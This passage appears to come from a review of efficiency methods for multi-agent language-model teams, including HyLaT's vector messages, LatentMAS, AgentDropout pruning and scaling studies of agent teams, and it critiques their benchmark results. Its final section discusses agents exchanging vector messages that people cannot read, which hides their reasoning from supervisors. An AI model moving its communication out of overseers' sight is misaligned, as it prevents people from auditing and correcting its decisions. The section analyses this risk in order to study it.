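Optima's agents write shorter text, while *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the text with vectors. A HyLaT agent sends six vectors in place of a written explanation, followed by its answer in words. To make each vector, the model feeds its last internal state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word.

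In the first stage of training, one model practises on questions that come with a written explanation and a short answer. It handles each question in two ways. In one pass it writes the explanation and the answer, and in the other it produces six vectors and then the answer. The training loss has three parts:

```
loss = error on the answer after the vectors
       + error on the written explanation and answer
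       + 20 · difference between the two internal states
                just before the answer
```

The last part pushes the vectors to leave the model in the same state as the written explanation would have.

In the second stage, two agents learn from conversations so that each can read the other's vectors. Some of these conversations are debates in which a small Llama model wrote the first round and GPT-5 wrote the second. Mou and colleagues kept only the debates that ended with a correct answer. In other conversations, the two agents solve a question that has been split into parts. Both stages are necessary. Without the second, 22% of outputs were malformed and average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 43.6%.

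The main test has three agents with two rounds each, on 300 questions from each of eight datasets. HyLaT had trained on five of these datasets. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, keep the five apart from the three new ones:

| System (Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters) | Five training datasets | Three new datasets | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 53.3% | 34.3% | 114 | 1.25 |
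| Plain-text team, untrained | 57.2% | 36.6% | 1,248 | 13.15 |
| EcoLANG, untrained | 55.2% | 38.0% | 960 | 10.04 |
| LatentMAS, adapted, untrained | 43.6% | 29.1% | 324 | 3.61 |
| Plain-text team, same training data | 69.1% | 40.6% | 505 | 5.47 |
| HyLaT | 69.5% | 38.3% | 72 | 1.47 |

EcoLANG, an earlier system by Mou and colleagues, uses a selection procedure to develop rules for concise communication. It adds these rules to the agents' instructions without changing the model.

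The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both teams trained on the same data. HyLaT, which replaces written explanations with vectors, used a seventh as many tokens as the other team and took about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy was the same on familiar datasets and slightly lower on new ones.

HyLaT's lead over the untrained single model is much harder to attribute to communication. The lead is 16 points on the datasets used in training and 4 points on the others. With a 3-billion-parameter model, HyLaT scored 82.9% on the training datasets, compared with 74.7% for the single model, but on the new datasets it scored 49.0% and the single model 50.1%. Most of the lead seems to come from practice on the kinds of question used in training. The comparison lacks a single model with the same training. Such a model would need only about 12 tokens to answer in HyLaT's format, since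 HyLaT's 72 tokens cover six messages.

Mou and colleagues don't report how often HyLaT's agents were already right in the first round, before they had received anything. They added random noise to the vectors and found that accuracy stayed stable up to a moderate level of noise. They interpret this as robustness, but accuracy would also stay stable if the agents mostly ignored the vectors. Using more agents or more rounds didn't consistently raise accuracy.

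### Economy or performance, but not both?

Mou and colleagues conclude that untrained methods "fail to balance efficiency and performance". With the 1-billion-parameter model, the untrained text teams scored up to 3.7 points higher on average than the single model but used 8 to 15 times as many tokens. LatentMAS used the fewest tokens of the untrained teams and scored 8 points lower than the single model.

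The tests with other models suggest a different conclusion. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the plain-text team averaged 65.2% over the eight datasets and the single model 65.5%. With Qwen2 1.5B, both averaged 52.8%. Untrained debate was therefore no more accurate than a single model in these tests. EcoLANG used 45% and 57% fewer tokens than the plain-text teams, respectively, and its accuracy was within about a point of theirs. So an untrained method can reduce a team's token use without making it worse, but the team still uses several times as many tokens as a single model that does about as well.

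The LatentMAS scores need even more caution. Zou, Qiu and colleagues designed LatentMAS (*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025) for agents that work in a fixed order, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent reasons in vectors and passes on its whole key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for every token it has processed. Only the last agent writes text. Mou and colleagues adapted LatentMAS to debates with several rounds, and they warn that their results may understate its performance. With Qwen2 1.5B, their version scored 0.3% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the adapted agents must have failed to produce usable answers.

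In its intended setting, LatentMAS did well. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, Zou and colleagues report these results with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| System | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.4% | 724 |
| Text team | 96.4% | 2,420 |
| LatentMAS | 98.6% | 581 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the text team scored 99.1% and LatentMAS scored 98.8%, again using far fewer tokens. Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS raised accuracy by up to 14.6%, cut output tokens by 71% to 84% and ran in about a quarter of the time. The finding that untrained methods improve either efficiency or performance, but not both, therefore holds for small models in debates but not for untrained methods in general.

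### What a token count leaves out

HyLaT's messages are 17 times shorter than the untrained text team's in tokens but more than 50 times larger in bytes. HyLaT's totals appear to count each vector as one token. *Beyond tokens* estimates that a text token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, but a vector of several thousand numbers takes tens of thousands of bits to store. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a vector has 2,048 numbers, so six vectors take about 25 KB at 16 bits per number. The untrained text team averaged 208 tokens per message, which would fit into about 0.4 KB.

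Moving 25 KB within one computer is trivial, and even a 100-megabit link would carry it in two milliseconds. Whole caches are much larger. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stores 73,728 numbers for each token, or 147 KB at 16 bits per number. The cache for a 1,000-token context is therefore 147 MB, which the receiver must also hold in memory. Sending it would take about 12 seconds over the 100-megabit link and 3 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit connection in a data centre. The same 1,000 tokens would be about 2 KB as text.

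A receiver that gets the cache doesn't have to process the text again, so the transfer can still save time. Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy*, compared text and caches in a simulated wireless network where one robot consults several assistants. Which was faster depended on the agents' computing power and the quality of the radio link, and choosing the medium separately for each link beat using either one throughout. They gave both media identical workloads, so their comparison covers delay but not the quality of the answers.

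Counts of output tokens also omit input tokens. When agents communicate in text, each message becomes input for its receivers, and the input can be much larger than the output. In one test of a text-based team on six benchmarks, the agents used an average of 4.7 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens per benchmark, compared with 76,000 and 102,000 for a single model. The LatentMAS saving of 71% to 84% covers only output tokens.

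### Pruning a team without training the models

Those figures come from *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which removed agents and links from a team but left the language models unchanged. The method gives every possible link a weight, starting at 0.5. It samples networks according to the weights, tries them on 40 practice questions and raises the weights of links that appear in successful networks. It then removes the least connected agents from each round, learns the weights again with a penalty that favours sparse networks, and removes the weakest links. An earlier method, AgentPrune, removes links but keeps every agent in every round.

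Results with Llama 3 8B, averaged over six benchmarks:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reasoning step by step | 65.6% | 76,000 | 102,000 |
| Full team | 65.7% | 4.7 million | 1.0 million |
| AgentPrune | 66.5% | 4.2 million | 1.0 million |
| AgentDropout, 20% removed | 68.7% | 3.3 million | 839,000 |
| AgentDropout, 40% removed | 66.5% | 1.9 million | 648,000 |
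| AgentDropout, 80% removed | 66.0% | 856,000 | 230,000 |

Removing 80% of the agents and links didn't lower accuracy below that of the full team. But the full team was no more accurate than one model, so teamwork had added almost no accuracy that pruning could remove. Pruning here mostly saves tokens that the team didn't need to use.

The version with 20% removed did better than both. It also beat versions in which Wang and colleagues chose either the agents or the links at random, which scored 66.7% and 66.1% respectively, so the learned choice may have helped. Some of the tests are small, though. The MMLU scores are consistent with a sample of 153 questions, of which AgentDropout answered four more correctly than the full team. With larger models, the lead over the full team shrank to about one point.

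AgentDropout also compared its pruned team with a single model that generated far fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the team scored 73.1% and generated about eight times as many tokens. In the Optima experiments, Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% on GSM8K when it answered each question eight times and the final answer was chosen by vote. The prompts may differ, but the two papers' single-model scores with one answer per question are close, at 70.5% and 71.5%. Eight attempts by one model would therefore probably have beaten the pruned team with about the same number of tokens.

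### Where messages help

The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work that require using tools over many steps. Besides a single agent, they ran a silent team, whose results the program simply joins together, and teams that communicate. In a centralised team, agents report to a coordinator. In a decentralised one, they debate with one another. Average success, in per cent:

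| Task | One agent | Silent team | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | – |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Communicating teams clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis. That work is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. Gains on web research and office tasks were small. Teams did slightly worse on software repair, but with 20 problems per configuration, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

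In Minecraft, dividing the task among agents lowered success, and messages recovered part of the loss. A single agent can craft a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team gives one agent the recipe, another the inventory that everyone can already see, and a third the crafting. Kim and colleagues describe the result as coordination using up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning, but the silent team did worst of all, and messages doubled its success rate. Messages also raised success over the silent team on four of the other five tasks. Some of that gain may come from reconciling the agents' results, which the silent team doesn't do. On the fifth task, command-line work, a coordinator lowered success from 35.0% to 27.8%, though again on only 20 problems.

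Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve for how success varies with the amount of messaging:

```
success = 0.73 + 0.28 · ln(messages per turn)
```

The paper's conclusion that gains level off near 0.39 messages per turn rests on thin evidence. The three communicating designs averaged 0.41, 0.39 and 0.24 messages per turn. The third, a hybrid of the other two, had a success rate of 45.2%, but the curve predicts 33%. The hybrid also took more turns. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for all three designs, so the experiment hardly varied the total. In a regression over all 260 configurations, neither messages per turn nor the number of agents had a significant effect by itself. That test was also weak, because it used the same messaging figure for a design on every task.

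It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the single agent had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid, although the two succeeded almost equally often. These claims can't both be true if they refer to the same token count. If the teams used more tokens, their few advantages over a single agent are less impressive.

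More agents helped up to a point. In a test with one to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best with fewer, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues found more generally that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. All nine models date from 2025, and a stronger model would exceed that success rate on more tasks.

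The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not use the fewest tokens overall. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the team's total kept rising as it grew past that size.

### Messages that people can't read

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that human language suits machines badly. They say a model has to compress its internal state into words and the next model has to reconstruct that state from them, so errors build up over a long exchange. They report no experiments. HyLaT's results give the argument only mixed support. With the smaller Llama model, the text team with the same training did as well as HyLaT, but with the larger one it did about two points worse.

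Zhou and colleagues accept that readable messages make it easier for people to supervise agents and intervene. *Beyond tokens* lists debugging, alignment audits and safety reviews among the uses of a readable record. Readability also doesn't have to reduce task success. When Chen and colleagues removed the readability term from Optima's reward, the alternating version used 31% fewer tokens on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but its score fell from 74.2 to 66.7. The messages had become so short that they left out necessary information.

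HyLaT keeps each agent's answer readable but encodes the explanation in vectors. Mou and colleagues found that these vectors cluster by dataset, so an observer with the right tools could perhaps tell a medical discussion from a social one, but they acknowledge that decoding them is still very difficult. A person checking a debate can see that an agent changed its answer from A to B, but not which argument led to the change.
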